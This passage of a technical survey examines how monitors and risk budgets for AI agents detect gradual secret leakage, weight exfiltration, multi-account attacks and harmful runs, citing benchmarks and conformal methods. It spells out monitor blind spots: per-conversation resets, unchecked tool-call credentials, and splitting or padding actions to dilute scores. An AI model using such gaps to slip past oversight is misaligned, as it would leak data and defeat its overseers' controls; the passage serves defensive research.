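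The chain rule also covers outputs that are harmless separately. Suppose an agent publishes the total pay of a ten-person team and then the total for everyone except Alice. If the salaries are unrelated, the second figure alone reveals nothing about Alice's pay. Together, the two figures reveal her pay exactly, and the second term of the chain rule includes all of that information.

The number of leaked bits doesn't measure harm, though, since a single bit can reveal whether a patient has a disease. A leak can also do its full damage before it is complete. For example, an attacker who knows 216 bits of a 256-bit encryption key has about a trillion possibilities left, few enough for a computer to search. A limit on leaked bits therefore has to be well below the length of the secret.

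### The NIMBUS leakage score

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) use the chain rule to look for agents that leak passwords or keys gradually over a conversation. Ideally, their monitor, NIMBUS, would keep the sum of the terms below a limit of B bits, but nobody can calculate those terms exactly for a language model, so NIMBUS estimates them.

After each reply, a trained model called a critic compares the reply with the agent's real secrets and with 16 alternatives. The more easily the critic can pick out the real ones, the more the reply reveals. The estimated leak is

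Î = log₂ 17 − loss,

where the loss is close to zero if the critic confidently picks the right secrets and log₂ 17, or 4.09, if it can't distinguish them from the alternatives. NIMBUS adds up these estimates. It removes suspicious parts of replies once the total reaches 90% of the limit, and blocks replies once the total reaches the limit.

Chauhan and Revankar tested NIMBUS on 50 synthetic 20-turn conversations, each with four to eight attempts to leak a small part of a secret.

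| Method | Conversations detected | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Searching replies for the secret | 0% | 0% |
| Planting decoy credentials | 6% | 0% |
| Llama Guard, one turn at a time | 12% | 4% |
| NIMBUS with a 10-bit limit | 90% | 0% |

The gap between NIMBUS and the other methods is too large to be chance. But the researchers built the conversations themselves. There were only 50, so the true detection rate on similar conversations could be from about 79% to 96%.

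The result of zero false blocks may mean little. Chauhan and Revankar say they measured false positives on 1,000 harmless prompts. If they tested NIMBUS on those prompts one at a time, it couldn't have blocked any, because a single turn can score at most 4.09 bits and the limit is 10 bits. Long harmless conversations would be a harder test. If the estimates were too high by an average of 0.05 bits per turn, the error alone would use up the limit in 200 turns.

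NIMBUS doesn't guarantee that a leak stays below the limit, and its designers don't claim it does. It estimates a lower bound on the information in a reply, but a guarantee needs an upper bound. A 128-bit key leaked in one reply would add at most 4.09 bits to the total, so other monitors have to catch large leaks. NIMBUS missed some conversations that ended before the total reached the limit, and the total resets to zero with each new conversation. It also doesn't check the credentials that agents put in tool calls, which Chauhan and Revankar call a severe blind spot because many agents use credentials mainly there.

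A defender who knows what an honest output would look like can put an upper bound on how much data an attacker hides in it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers a compromised server that hides pieces of a model's weights in ordinary replies. A trusted server reruns a random sample of the replies with the same model and random seed. Rerunning an honest reply produces nearly the same text, so hidden data can fit only into the small variations that hardware causes. If the check allows τ bits of unexplained variation per token (a word or part of a word), a reply of ℓ tokens can carry at most about ℓτ hidden bits without triggering it.

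For one model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At 1,000 gigabytes of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The proof assumes that the checking code and logs are trustworthy, that the attacker can't predict which replies will be checked, and that the data can't leave by any other route. The false-alarm rate is unclear because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 1% in one place and 0.01% in another.

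This approach wouldn't work for most of an agent's actions, because a rerun can show whether a model produced an email but not whether the email should have contained a customer's address.

### Privacy budgets

Differential privacy protects people in a database by adding random noise to each answer. It also uses a quantity that adds up, called privacy loss. An answer's privacy loss is at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any possible result by a factor of at most e^ε.

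For two answers with separate noise, the factors multiply to give e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the privacy losses add. Ten answers with a loss of 0.05 each have a total loss of at most 0.5, the same limit as for one answer with a loss of 0.5. This is true even if an agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A database operator can therefore set a total budget for ε and stop answering once the agent has used it up.

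The sum is an upper limit and can be much too high for many small losses. A standard refinement, called advanced composition, limits the total loss from k answers to

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

in return for a small allowance, δ, for the guarantee to fail. With 100 answers at 0.1 each and δ set to one in 100,000, the limit falls from 10 to about 5.9.

These guarantees apply only to answers with the right amount of noise. They suit an agent that asks for statistics about customers, but not one that needs to read a customer's actual address. A single budget also has to cover everyone who might pool their answers. If two agents each have a budget of 0.5 and share what they learn, the total loss can reach 1.

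### Cash deposits and the law

US banks have had to report cash transactions over $10,000 since 1972. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, the Treasury added a rule in 1987 that banks must combine related transactions, because some customers were splitting them to avoid a report.

The current rule, *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* in the eCFR, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash paid in and cash taken out separately. Each total covers all of its domestic branches, so using a second branch doesn't start a new count.

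A limit on a total works only if someone can add up all the amounts that count toward it. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, considered a case in which a customer gave cash to two agents of the same money-transfer company on one day. Neither agent knew about the other payment, but the company knew about both. Similarly, a safeguard that runs separately inside each AI agent has no information about the other agents' actions. If a company's AI agents split purchases under a shared budget, the company needs a total that covers all their purchases.

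The bank's total starts again each business day, so it misses transactions spread over several days. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers these by making it a crime to split transactions "for the purpose of evading" a report, with up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The government has to show that the person knew about the reporting requirement and meant to evade it, but the money itself can be legal. The law therefore combines a daily total, which ignores intent, with an offence that depends on intent and can cover any number of days.

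Judging intent from a pattern of deposits can hurt honest customers. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by TIGTA, the watchdog for the US tax authority (the IRS), examined a random sample of cases from 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized money for suspected structuring. The money was legal in 252 of the 278 investigations where the auditors could determine its source. The IRS found tax violations in only 21 of those 252, and the government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

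Investigators had relied mainly on the pattern of transactions and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. In 54 investigations, the owners gave realistic explanations or defences, but in 43 of those TIGTA found no evidence that the IRS had considered what the owners said. ABA Banking Journal (2017) reported that owners' reasons for small deposits included insurance requirements and personal safety. For example, a shop whose insurance covers only a limited amount of cash on the premises has a good reason to make frequent small deposits.

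These figures show that splitting was weak evidence of the serious crimes that the seizures were meant to stop. The 91% of owners may still have been guilty of structuring, since splitting legal money to avoid a report is an offence. In October 2014, the IRS stopped pursuing such seizures of legal money outside exceptional circumstances. Similarly, a safeguard could wrongly shut down an agent for making many small exports when the database limits the size of each one. Many small exports are a good reason to check the total and ask about the purpose.

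The reports are also a burden. Banks and other businesses filed about 167 million from 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies looked at only about 5.4% of them through the main search system. Some businesses told GAO that the rules for combining transactions were unclear, and some agencies said large combined reports about unrelated people weren't useful. If the threshold had kept up with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and businesses would have filed at least 90% fewer reports each year since 2014. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering a higher threshold and may also take into account how long a bank has known a customer.

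### Linking activity across sessions

A monitor for AI agents can also combine evidence from several requests, which appears to help consistently within a single conversation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared monitors that saw only the latest message with monitors that saw the whole conversation so far, on harmful tasks spread over several requests. Seeing the whole conversation raised AUROC by 0.033 to 0.089 for all nine models tested. But the benchmark took its harmful requests from the dataset that first showed this effect, so the result isn't fully independent confirmation.

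Evidence spread over several accounts is harder to combine, because the monitor first has to find the requests that belong together. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that does this in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system places the request in a group with similar earlier requests from any account.
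3. It adds up the highest few scores in the group and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. Each of those scores also has to exceed a minimum.
4. If both conditions hold, a language model reviews the suspicious requests together and decides whether to block the new one.

A single request with a high enough score can also trigger the review.

The third step is an additive rule that uses only the highest scores and applies a minimum. Because it uses only the highest scores, many nearly harmless requests can't build up a high total, and adding harmless requests can't lower the total as it would an average. The minimum also prevents false alarms, but as with any floor, the monitor may miss evidence that falls below it.

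In simulated traffic, Brown and colleagues hid cyberattacks that were spread over several accounts. They compared their monitor with a standard one that used the same language model but checked only one conversation at a time. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a block |
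|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Linked | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Linked | 65.8% | 1.47% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the linked monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attacks than the standard monitor in the heavier traffic. With looser settings, the linked monitor caught 85.0% of attacks in that traffic and wrongly interrupted 4.30% of harmless conversations. The standard monitor had to interrupt 9.01% of them to catch as many attacks.

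Linking also reduced the paper's measure of harmful steps before detection from 37.2 to 25.4. Part of this improvement comes from catching more attacks, because the measure counts every step of a missed attack.

The false-alarm rates are still high for a large service. At 1.47%, about 400 of 27,200 harmless conversations would contain a wrongful block. Attacks probably make up far less than one in a hundred real conversations, and Brown and colleagues found that the advantage of linking shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large. The added delay was negligible for about 99% of requests because few needed the joint review.

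Another of their results supports keeping a total across sessions. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early on and then levelled off.

All of this depends on knowing or guessing which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a service can't link the identities behind related requests, monitoring past requests can't provide robust protection while keeping false blocks rare. The service then needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable identity checks.

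## Testing a rule against what actually happened

A rule can pass the splitting test and still give its highest scores to the wrong runs. To check for this, a developer has to compare each rule's scores with the outcomes of past runs. Several studies from 2026 made such comparisons, but most predicted whether an agent would fail at its task, and an agent can fail without doing harm.

### How to run the test

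1. Collect complete runs and label each one by what happened, such as whether customer data left the company.
2. Score every action once, then combine the same scores under each rule.
3. Measure how well each rule ranks harmful runs above harmless ones.
4. Compare any predicted probabilities or losses with the real ones.
5. Repeat the comparison among runs of about the same length.
6. Add harmless steps to some runs, split actions in others, and check whether the ranking survives.

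The labels have to come from evidence that the scorer didn't produce, such as a network log or the final state of a database. If one model both scores the actions and labels the outcomes, any danger it overlooks will count as a correct prediction. The developer also has to label some runs that no safeguard flagged, because otherwise the test can't reveal misses. With 100,000 runs, the developer could check the 1,000 that look most dangerous and a random 1,000 of the rest. Each harmful run in the random sample would then count as 99 harmful runs in the estimated total.

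To calculate AUROC, the developer pairs every harmful run with every harmless one and finds the share of pairs in which the harmful run scores higher, counting ties as half. With 20 harmful and 200 harmless runs, there are 4,000 pairs, so a rule that scores the harmful run higher in 3,200 of them, with no ties, has an AUROC of 0.8. With so few harmful runs, the margin of error is about 0.12. When the developer picks the best of several rules, part of that rule's lead comes from luck, so the developer should calculate its final AUROC on runs that weren't used to choose it.

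Calibration needs a separate check. For the additive rule, the developer can compare total predicted loss over all runs with total actual loss. For the probabilistic rule, the developer can calculate the expected calibration error, as for single actions. The maximum rule doesn't predict a run's probability of harm, so the developer can test only its ranking.

The Brier score, another common measure, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where harm counts as 1 and no harm as 0. Lower is better, but a low score can mislead when harm is rare. If 1% of runs cause harm, predicting 1% for every run gives a score of 0.0099 without distinguishing dangerous runs from safe ones, so a useful rule has to score lower than that.

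### Length, padding and splitting

The sum of a run's action scores grows with the number of actions, so it can predict harm even if the scores don't distinguish risky actions from safe ones. Suppose a scorer gives every action 0.01, and a developer tests it on 100 runs of 20 actions and 100 runs of 200 actions. Harm occurred in 10 of the short runs and 50 of the long ones. Every short run totals 0.2 and every long run totals 2, which gives an AUROC of 0.74 across all 200 runs. Among runs of the same length, the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

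The 0.74 is real, because the longer runs did cause more harm. But counting the actions would have predicted harm just as well, so the developer should report the score from counting alongside the 0.74. The same effect appears in real agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) found that, on simulated household tasks, multiplying random numbers, one per step, predicted success about as well as multiplying the agent's stated confidences.

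In the next test, the developer adds harmless actions to each run, which makes it longer without changing the harm. For example, a harmful run might have one action that scores 0.5 and nineteen that each score 0.01, while a harmless run has twenty actions that each score 0.02. The developer then adds 40 actions that each score 0.01 to both runs.

| Run | Maximum | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
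| Harmful | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.69 |
| Harmful, padded | 0.50 | 0.018 | 1.09 |
| Harmless | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.40 |
| Harmless, padded | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.80 |

Padding the harmful run lowers its average below that of the original harmless run, and padding the harmless run raises its sum above that of the original harmful run. The maximum rule gets both comparisons right, but it fails if the agent splits the 0.5 action into fifty actions of 0.01, which would leave the sum at 0.69. Each of the three rules fails at least one test, so the developer has to decide which change is most likely in practice.

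### Which rule best predicts task failure

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared how rules performed on web research tasks. Five open-weight models searched and read web pages to answer hard questions from three benchmarks, giving 15 combinations of model and benchmark. The agents output a confidence score from 0 to 100 at every step, and a language model checked each final answer against the correct one.

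In *GRUET*, Liang, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran a similar comparison on coding tasks with nine models and five benchmarks. At each turn, they sampled the model 14 more times, merged reasoning steps that meant the same thing, and gave the turn a higher uncertainty score if the reasoning branched more.

Averaging each paper's published AUROC figures gives very different rankings of the rules:

| Score used for the run | Web research | Coding |
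|---|---|---|
| First step | not tested | 0.66 |
| Last step | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Average of all steps | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Least certain step | 0.69 | not tested |
| Average of the least certain quarter | not tested | 0.75 |
| Most certain step | 0.82 | not tested |

Li and colleagues give their own average for the last step as 0.85. In web research, judging a run by its last step worked better than using the average, the least certain step or the most certain step in all 15 combinations, but in coding it was the worst of the six rules tested.

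This is probably because the two last-step scores measure different things. An agent that states its confidence at the end has the whole run in its context, so its answer is closer to a judgement of the run than to a score for one action. The coding score measures only how much the reasoning varied on the final turn.

The best rule depended on the confidence score, even for the same runs. Taking the least certain step, the equivalent of the maximum rule, did worst in web research. But Li and colleagues also tested a score based on the least predictable word in each step. With that score, the least certain step reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.67 for the last step and 0.62 for the average across steps.

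Using only the first turn of a 40-turn run takes 14 extra samples instead of the 560 needed to average all turns. But its AUROC is 0.66, a lot worse than the average's 0.76, though Liang and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

In Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, the choice of rule could reverse a result. They tested five models on four sets of tool-use tasks, including customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. One of their scores is the probability that the model assigned to the text of its chosen action. For the model Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, this score predicted success as follows:

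| How the turns were combined | AUROC |
|---|---|
| First turn | 0.23 |
| Average, with more weight on early turns | 0.79 |
| Plain average | 0.73 |
| Average, with more weight on late turns | 0.55 |
| Least certain turn | 0.50 |
| Last turn | 0.42 |

Using the first turn instead of the plain average lowered the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.228. That is worse than chance, with the failed run ranked above the successful one in 77% of pairs. Only 23 of the 114 runs failed, so the figures are uncertain by roughly 0.10 to 0.15, which is too little to explain the gap.

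The number of turns alone did better than any row in the table. Successful runs averaged 17.2 turns and failed runs 25.4, so ranking shorter runs as more likely to succeed gave an AUROC of 0.81. With another model, MiniMax-M3, the same method gave 0.52 on these tasks. Any rule should therefore be compared with run length, even though length doesn't predict success reliably.

These results also show the danger of choosing a rule after seeing the outcomes. Picking the best variant separately for each of the 15 customer-service combinations gave an average AUROC of 0.62, but the best single variant averaged 0.53 across all 15, barely above chance.

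None of the three studies tested a plain sum, so they provide no direct evidence about the additive rule.

### Signals during the run

A score that works only at the end of a run can't be used to stop the run early. In the web research tests, none of the signals had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. Tracking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62. A classifier trained on five signals together did no better than the agent's stated confidence.

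Early confidence was also a weak predictor when Li and colleagues tried two prompts that asked about the final answer, using one model on two benchmarks. The main prompt asked how likely the next step was to find relevant information, which is weak evidence about the final answer, so its wording could explain part of this failure.

Their explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search and start another. On the benchmark BrowseComp, 87% of runs contained at least one switch, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent's confidence in a search it later drops is only weakly related to whether its final answer is correct. The correlation between confidence and success was below 0.15 before the last switch and 0.3 to 0.5 five steps after it.

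The final confidence was good for ranking runs but badly calibrated. The agents' average confidence was 77% halfway through and still 65% at the end, although only 31% of the runs succeeded. A developer who used these numbers as probabilities would greatly underestimate the chance of failure.

Li and colleagues recommend waiting until the end of a run and restarting the task if confidence is low. With a similar number of steps, this gave more correct answers than pausing to reconsider during the run, for both models on all three benchmarks. Restarting suits web searches, which change almost nothing outside the agent, but it doesn't help if the agent has already emailed a private file to an outsider.

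Early confidence was more useful when agents worked in a command line, where their actions leave lasting changes. Halfway through a run, three models had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 on these tasks, and only half of the runs contained a switch. These results are encouraging for safeguards, because harmful actions also tend to leave lasting changes, but the test measured success or failure at the task, not harm.

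### Why harm may behave differently

All of these studies predict task failure, so their rankings of the rules may not hold for predicting harm. An agent can fail harmlessly by giving a wrong answer, or leak a file while successfully completing its task.

An agent can also do harm with complete confidence. One way to measure confidence is to run the agent again and see whether it does the same thing. In Bouchard and Chauhan's customer-service tests, when an agent failed the same task twice, a model judge found that both attempts reached the same outcome 40% of the time. An agent that misunderstands its permissions could break them just as consistently.

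Harm is also often harder to reverse than failure. A later step can rescue a failing search, which helps explain why the least certain step predicted failure so poorly, but it usually can't undo a leak. The maximum rule might therefore work better for harm than it did for failure, though somebody would have to test it on harmful runs.

### Detecting harmful runs

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 596 runs, averaging 24 steps, for trouble that agents cause without an attacker. A language model made most of the risky runs by inserting one to three mistakes, such as paying someone without confirming the account number, into safe synthetic runs. Another 60 runs, half of them risky, reconstruct patterns from audits of office agents. Three people reviewed the synthetic runs, and the benchmark includes only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable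 but removes many of the unclear cases that a real safeguard would face.

Models classified each complete synthetic run as risky or safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest among the models, with 80.3 out of 100 on a measure that averages performance on safe and risky runs, while people scored 91.0. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 350 of the 400 risky runs and 33 of the 136 safe ones. Its accuracy was 84.5%, but flagging every run would have given 74.6% because most runs were risky.

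Specialised guard models did much worse with their standard prompts, and the best of them scored 53.2. But on the 60 reconstructed runs, the same guard scored about 78 and tied for first place. So a developer can't assume that the best model on one set of runs will be best on another.

Finding the risky step was harder than recognising a risky run. An answer counted as correct if it was within three steps of the risky step, a range that covers almost 30% of an average run. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 59.4 on location alone, while people scored 89.6. When models also had to name which of twelve kinds of mistake the agent had made, the best score in the main comparison was 36.7, and people scored 73.2. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose slightly, to 37.9, when it had no extra reasoning time.

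If a model often can't tell which step is risky, its step scores will be poor, and changing the rule that combines them won't fix that. But Wang and colleagues didn't score the steps separately and combine the results, so the benchmark doesn't show how much worse that approach would be.

One test measured whether models could recognise risk before a run ended. It compared 400 risky runs, each cut off immediately after the first risky action, with 400 partial safe runs.

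| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Risky runs flagged | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete runs | 88% | 24% |
| Partial runs | 40% | 7% |

These rates can also be calculated from the published scores. The model flagged fewer runs of both kinds, so part of the drop comes from a general tendency to flag less. But the gap between the two rates also shrank, from 63 to 34 percentage points, so the model was worse at telling the two kinds of run apart. Each partial run already included the first mistake, so even a correct flag would sometimes have come too late.

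### Compressing evidence from the whole run

Hong and colleagues built TRACE to find evidence scattered across long runs. One model reads the whole run and compresses it into 16 learned vectors (lists of numbers). A second model reads the original run along with those vectors and estimates the probability that the run is unsafe. Training adjusts the vectors to preserve the evidence most useful for that estimate.

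Hong and colleagues tested TRACE with four underlying models. With one of them, Qwen3-8B, the accuracies were:

| Method | ASSEBench | Pre-Ex-Bench | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80.2% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| AgentAuditor, which consults safety guidelines | 80.8% | 69.8% | 78.6% |
| MAGE, which keeps running notes of limited size | 83.1% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| TRACE | 91.6% | 92.1% | 93.4% |

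TRACE had a clear lead on the first benchmark and a small one on the other two. Runs in R-Judge average only 5.4 steps, so there was little for TRACE to compress. No method in the table scores each step separately and then takes the maximum or sum of the scores, so the comparison doesn't show whether TRACE beats those rules.

Removing the 16 vectors cut accuracy on R-Judge from 93.4% to 47.9%. This drop is weaker evidence for compression than its size suggests, because the second model was frozen except for its final decision layer and had learned very little about the task without the vectors. Ordinary fine-tuning, which reached 92.4%, is a fairer comparison.

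None of these studies tested padding a run with harmless agent actions. The closest experiment increased the amount of context from almost none to more than 8,000 words. TRACE's safety rate, the benchmark's measure of performance, fell from 79% to 76%, while MAGE's fell from 78% to 55%. This is probably because MAGE has to select what to record before it's clear what will matter later. The added text was also ordered by relevance, unlike the harmless actions in a real run. The experiment didn't split actions into smaller ones, so it tested only one of the ways an agent's risk can become harder to detect.

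### Reading the whole run or combining step scores

The best evidence that whole-run reading is more accurate comes from predicting task failure. In Bouchard and Chauhan's study, using the agent's own model to judge the complete transcript gave an average AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for combined token probabilities. Each average uses the best variant for each combination of model and task. This favours token probabilities, which had many more variants, so the real advantage of whole-run reading may be larger.

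Whole-run judging was still unreliable. When the model had to answer true or false, its AUROC ranged from 0.85 for one combination to 0.23 for another. Comparing the kinds of action an agent took across several attempts did slightly better on average, at 0.71, but it required three more complete runs, each of which could cause harm if the agent were using real tools.

A separate model can also read the run before it finishes. In one test, Li and colleagues had GLM-5.1 look for repeated failed searches in another model's unfinished runs. Halfway through a run, GLM-5.1's AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.93 compared with 0.81.

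The compute needed for whole-run reading depends on how often the safeguard does it. Suppose a run has 200 actions, and each action and its result together take 500 tokens.

| What the safeguard reads | Total tokens read | When it can react |
|---|---|---|
| Each action separately | 100,000 | At every action |
| The whole run once | 100,000 | After the run |
| The run so far, every 20 actions | 550,000 | Up to 19 actions late |
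| The run so far, at every action | 10 million | At every action |

Reusing earlier computation can reduce the larger figures. Delay also matters, because an agent that waits for a check before every action waits 200 times. A check that runs alongside the agent avoids the wait but may finish after a harmful action has already happened.

A sensible design uses both methods. The safeguard can check each action before it runs, so it can still block an irreversible one, and use the combined score to decide when a model should read the full history. Brown and colleagues' monitor for attacks spread over several accounts works similarly. A final reading of the complete run can catch some of what the earlier checks missed, but only in time to limit the damage or prevent a repeat. The threshold for each check needs its own calibration data.

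### The missing data on real harm

The most useful dataset would contain ordinary agent runs, a score for every action, and a record of any harm that followed. HINTBench is not such a dataset. Most of its runs are synthetic, and the 60 reconstructed ones contain no original logs, because those logs held private business information. About 72% of its runs are risky, far more than a company would expect in normal use, so its results can't show how many false alarms a reviewer would receive.

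The size of the harm is missing too. A "safe" or "unsafe" label is enough to test ranking, but not to test whether an additive score predicts the total loss.

Collecting the data would take a lot of work. If one ordinary run in 1,000 causes harm, a team would have to label about 20,000 randomly chosen runs to find 20 harmful ones. Sampling more heavily from suspicious runs would reduce the work, but rare harms among runs with low risk scores would remain hard to count.

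Companies could share some of this data without publishing private logs. Researchers can compare the maximum, additive and probabilistic rules using only the list of scores for each run and the harm that followed. They would need the actions only to test splitting or to improve the scorer.

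## Setting the limit and deciding when it resets

A team with a rule that ranks past runs well still has to choose the score at which to stop a run. It can calibrate this threshold on past runs so that only a chosen share of future runs cause harm. It can also budget the total loss its agents may risk over a day or a month, which catches small losses spread over many runs.

### Calibrating a threshold on whole runs

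CARB, short for conformal agent risk budget, is a method in *G-CARB* for choosing the threshold from old logs. The logs have to come from runs that no safeguard interrupted, and they have to record any harm and when it happened. The team then does the following:

1. Pick a candidate threshold λ and replay each run up to the first action that scores above it. The safeguard would have stopped the run just before that action.
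2. Give the run a loss of 1 if any harm occurred before the stop and 0 if none did. Harm counts even if the agent later repaired it.
3. Repeat this for the other candidate thresholds.
4. Choose the highest threshold whose corrected average loss stays within the limit α.

For n runs with losses L₁(λ), L₂(λ), … Lₙ(λ), the condition is

(1 + L₁(λ) + L₂(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 counts the next run as harmful, which protects against a sample that happens to contain too few harmful runs. Suppose a team has 99 logged runs and wants at most 5% of runs to cause harm.

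| Threshold | Runs with harm before the stop | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 2 | 3% |
| **0.5** | **4** | **5%** |
| 0.6 | 7 | 8% |
| 1.0 (never stops) | 12 | 13% |

The team would choose 0.5, because it lets the agent do the most work within the limit. With n logged runs, the corrected average is always at least 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 runs and a 0.1% limit at least 999. With only the minimum number of runs, the threshold has to be strict enough to prevent harm in every one of them.

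This applies conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses past cases to limit the average loss on the next one. It assumes the past and future runs are exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same mix of work. Unlike the probabilistic rule, it allows the actions within a run to depend on each other in any way, and the scores don't have to be probabilities.

CARB stops a run at the first action whose risk is above the threshold, so it uses the maximum rule. That rule ignores the length of a run, but calibrating on complete runs makes up for this if future runs are about as long as the logged ones. The team has to calibrate again if the agent starts working for five times as long, or if attackers start splitting their actions in ways that the old logs don't contain.

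The guarantee holds on average, so harm can exceed the limit in a particular month. It covers only the kinds of harm that the logs record. The replay is accurate only if the safeguard does nothing until it ends the run. When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent tries something else, which we can't predict from an old log.

### Why a limit per action fails

*CORA*, the safeguard for phone agents, applies conformal risk control to single actions instead. A user can set its limit so that, on average, at most 1% of proposed actions are harmful and still get through. For an agent that takes 100 actions per run, this allows an average of one harmful action per run. The 1% counts blocked actions in the total, so if CORA blocked half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of those it let through could be harmful.

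Harmless actions make a per-action limit even weaker. Suppose every run has 100 actions, and 30% of runs contain one harmful action. Then 0.3% of actions are harmful, which is within a 1% limit. If the agent added 200 harmless file reads to each run, the rate would fall to 0.1%, but 30% of runs would still cause harm. *G-CARB* proves that long enough runs can meet any per-action limit in this way.

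The paper also compared the two kinds of limit on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results may contain an attacker's instructions. The comparison used 984 logged runs each from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, split at random into calibration and test halves 200 times. With no safeguard, 13.3% of Qwen2.5's runs and 22.5% of Qwen3's caused harm.

| Model | Limit | Harmful runs with a limit per action | Harmful runs with a limit per run | Tasks completed with a limit per run |
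|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 13.3% | 3.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 13.3% | 7.7% | 26.1% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 15.4% | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 22.5% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

In three of the four rows, the per-action limit did not change the share of harmful runs compared with no safeguard, while the per-run limit reduced it in all four. But the per-action scorer had no access to earlier actions, which may explain part of the difference.

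The last column shows how the safeguard affected task completion. Qwen2.5 completed 43.6% of its tasks without a safeguard, and the 5% limit prevented more than half of that work. For Qwen3, the same limit stopped 99% of runs. Calibration can keep harm within the limit even with a poor scorer, but only by stopping a lot of harmless work.

*G-CARB* tries to reduce this problem by giving the scorer fewer records. It keeps the earlier actions that are visibly linked to the proposed one, such as by a shared file identifier or copied text. Compared with using the full history, this roughly halved the number of records and raised the share of tasks Qwen2.5 completed at the 5% limit by ten percentage points.

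However, a random selection of the same size did about as well. The run-level figures in the table are for this random version. The scorer adds points for private data or injected text anywhere in the records it receives, even when the proposed action is unrelated to them. Any shorter selection contains less of this material, so the safeguard stops fewer harmless runs.

The links did matter in runs that the researchers built to test them, which included 80 leaks and 240 similar but harmless runs. With a 10% limit, every version of the safeguard stopped all the leaks. The safeguard also stopped 33% of the harmless runs when it used the full history and 67% when it used the random selection, but none when it used the linked selection. When the researchers removed both the identifiers and the matching text from the scorer's input, the safeguard stopped no leaks. An agent that paraphrased a private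 file could have a similar effect.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

ToolChain-CRC, the method from Opoku and Banahene, uses the same formula but applies the threshold to the probabilistic score of the whole run. It also counts harm differently, giving a failed run a loss of 1 if the system accepts it and 0 if the system rejects it.

This makes sense for an agent that only answers questions, because nobody acts on a rejected answer. But it is the wrong measure for an agent that has already emailed a private file. Rejecting that run afterwards would give it a loss of zero, whereas CARB would still count the leak.

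ToolChain-CRC also adjusts for changes in the agent's work by giving more weight to past runs that resemble the current ones. Opoku and Banahene tested this on question answering, with a risk limit of 8%, after making the questions harder and the document search less reliable. Checking only the final answer gave a risk of 35.5%, and checking the whole run without the adjustment gave 22.9%. The full method reduced the risk to 5.5%, but it intervened in 86% of tasks.

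The paper defines risk as a share of all tasks, including rejected ones. If the 5.5% follows that definition, about 40% of accepted tasks failed. A system can therefore have a low risk figure because it accepts very few tasks, so the team should also check how often accepted runs fail.

The theoretical guarantee was probably too weak to cover this test. After the work changes, the guarantee requires a safety margin that is larger when fewer past runs resemble the current ones. The test had the equivalent of about 321 relevant runs. With 100 candidate thresholds and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the margin would be 10.9 percentage points, which is more than the limit itself.

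### Checking the worst outcomes against a budget

A threshold on each action's score doesn't account for the risk an agent has already taken. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives each run a risk budget and subtracts every action's risk score from it. Before the next action, the system samples 200 possible results, scores each one, and averages roughly the worst 5%, weighting the worst of these slightly more. If this average exceeds the remaining budget, the system cancels the action and tries another. After about three failed attempts, it ends the run with a safe reply.

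Suppose 190 of the 200 sampled results would each use 1 unit of the budget and the other ten would each use 30. The plain average is 2.45, while the average of the worst results is above 25. With 15 units left, a check based on the plain average would allow the action, but Pan and colleagues' check would block it.

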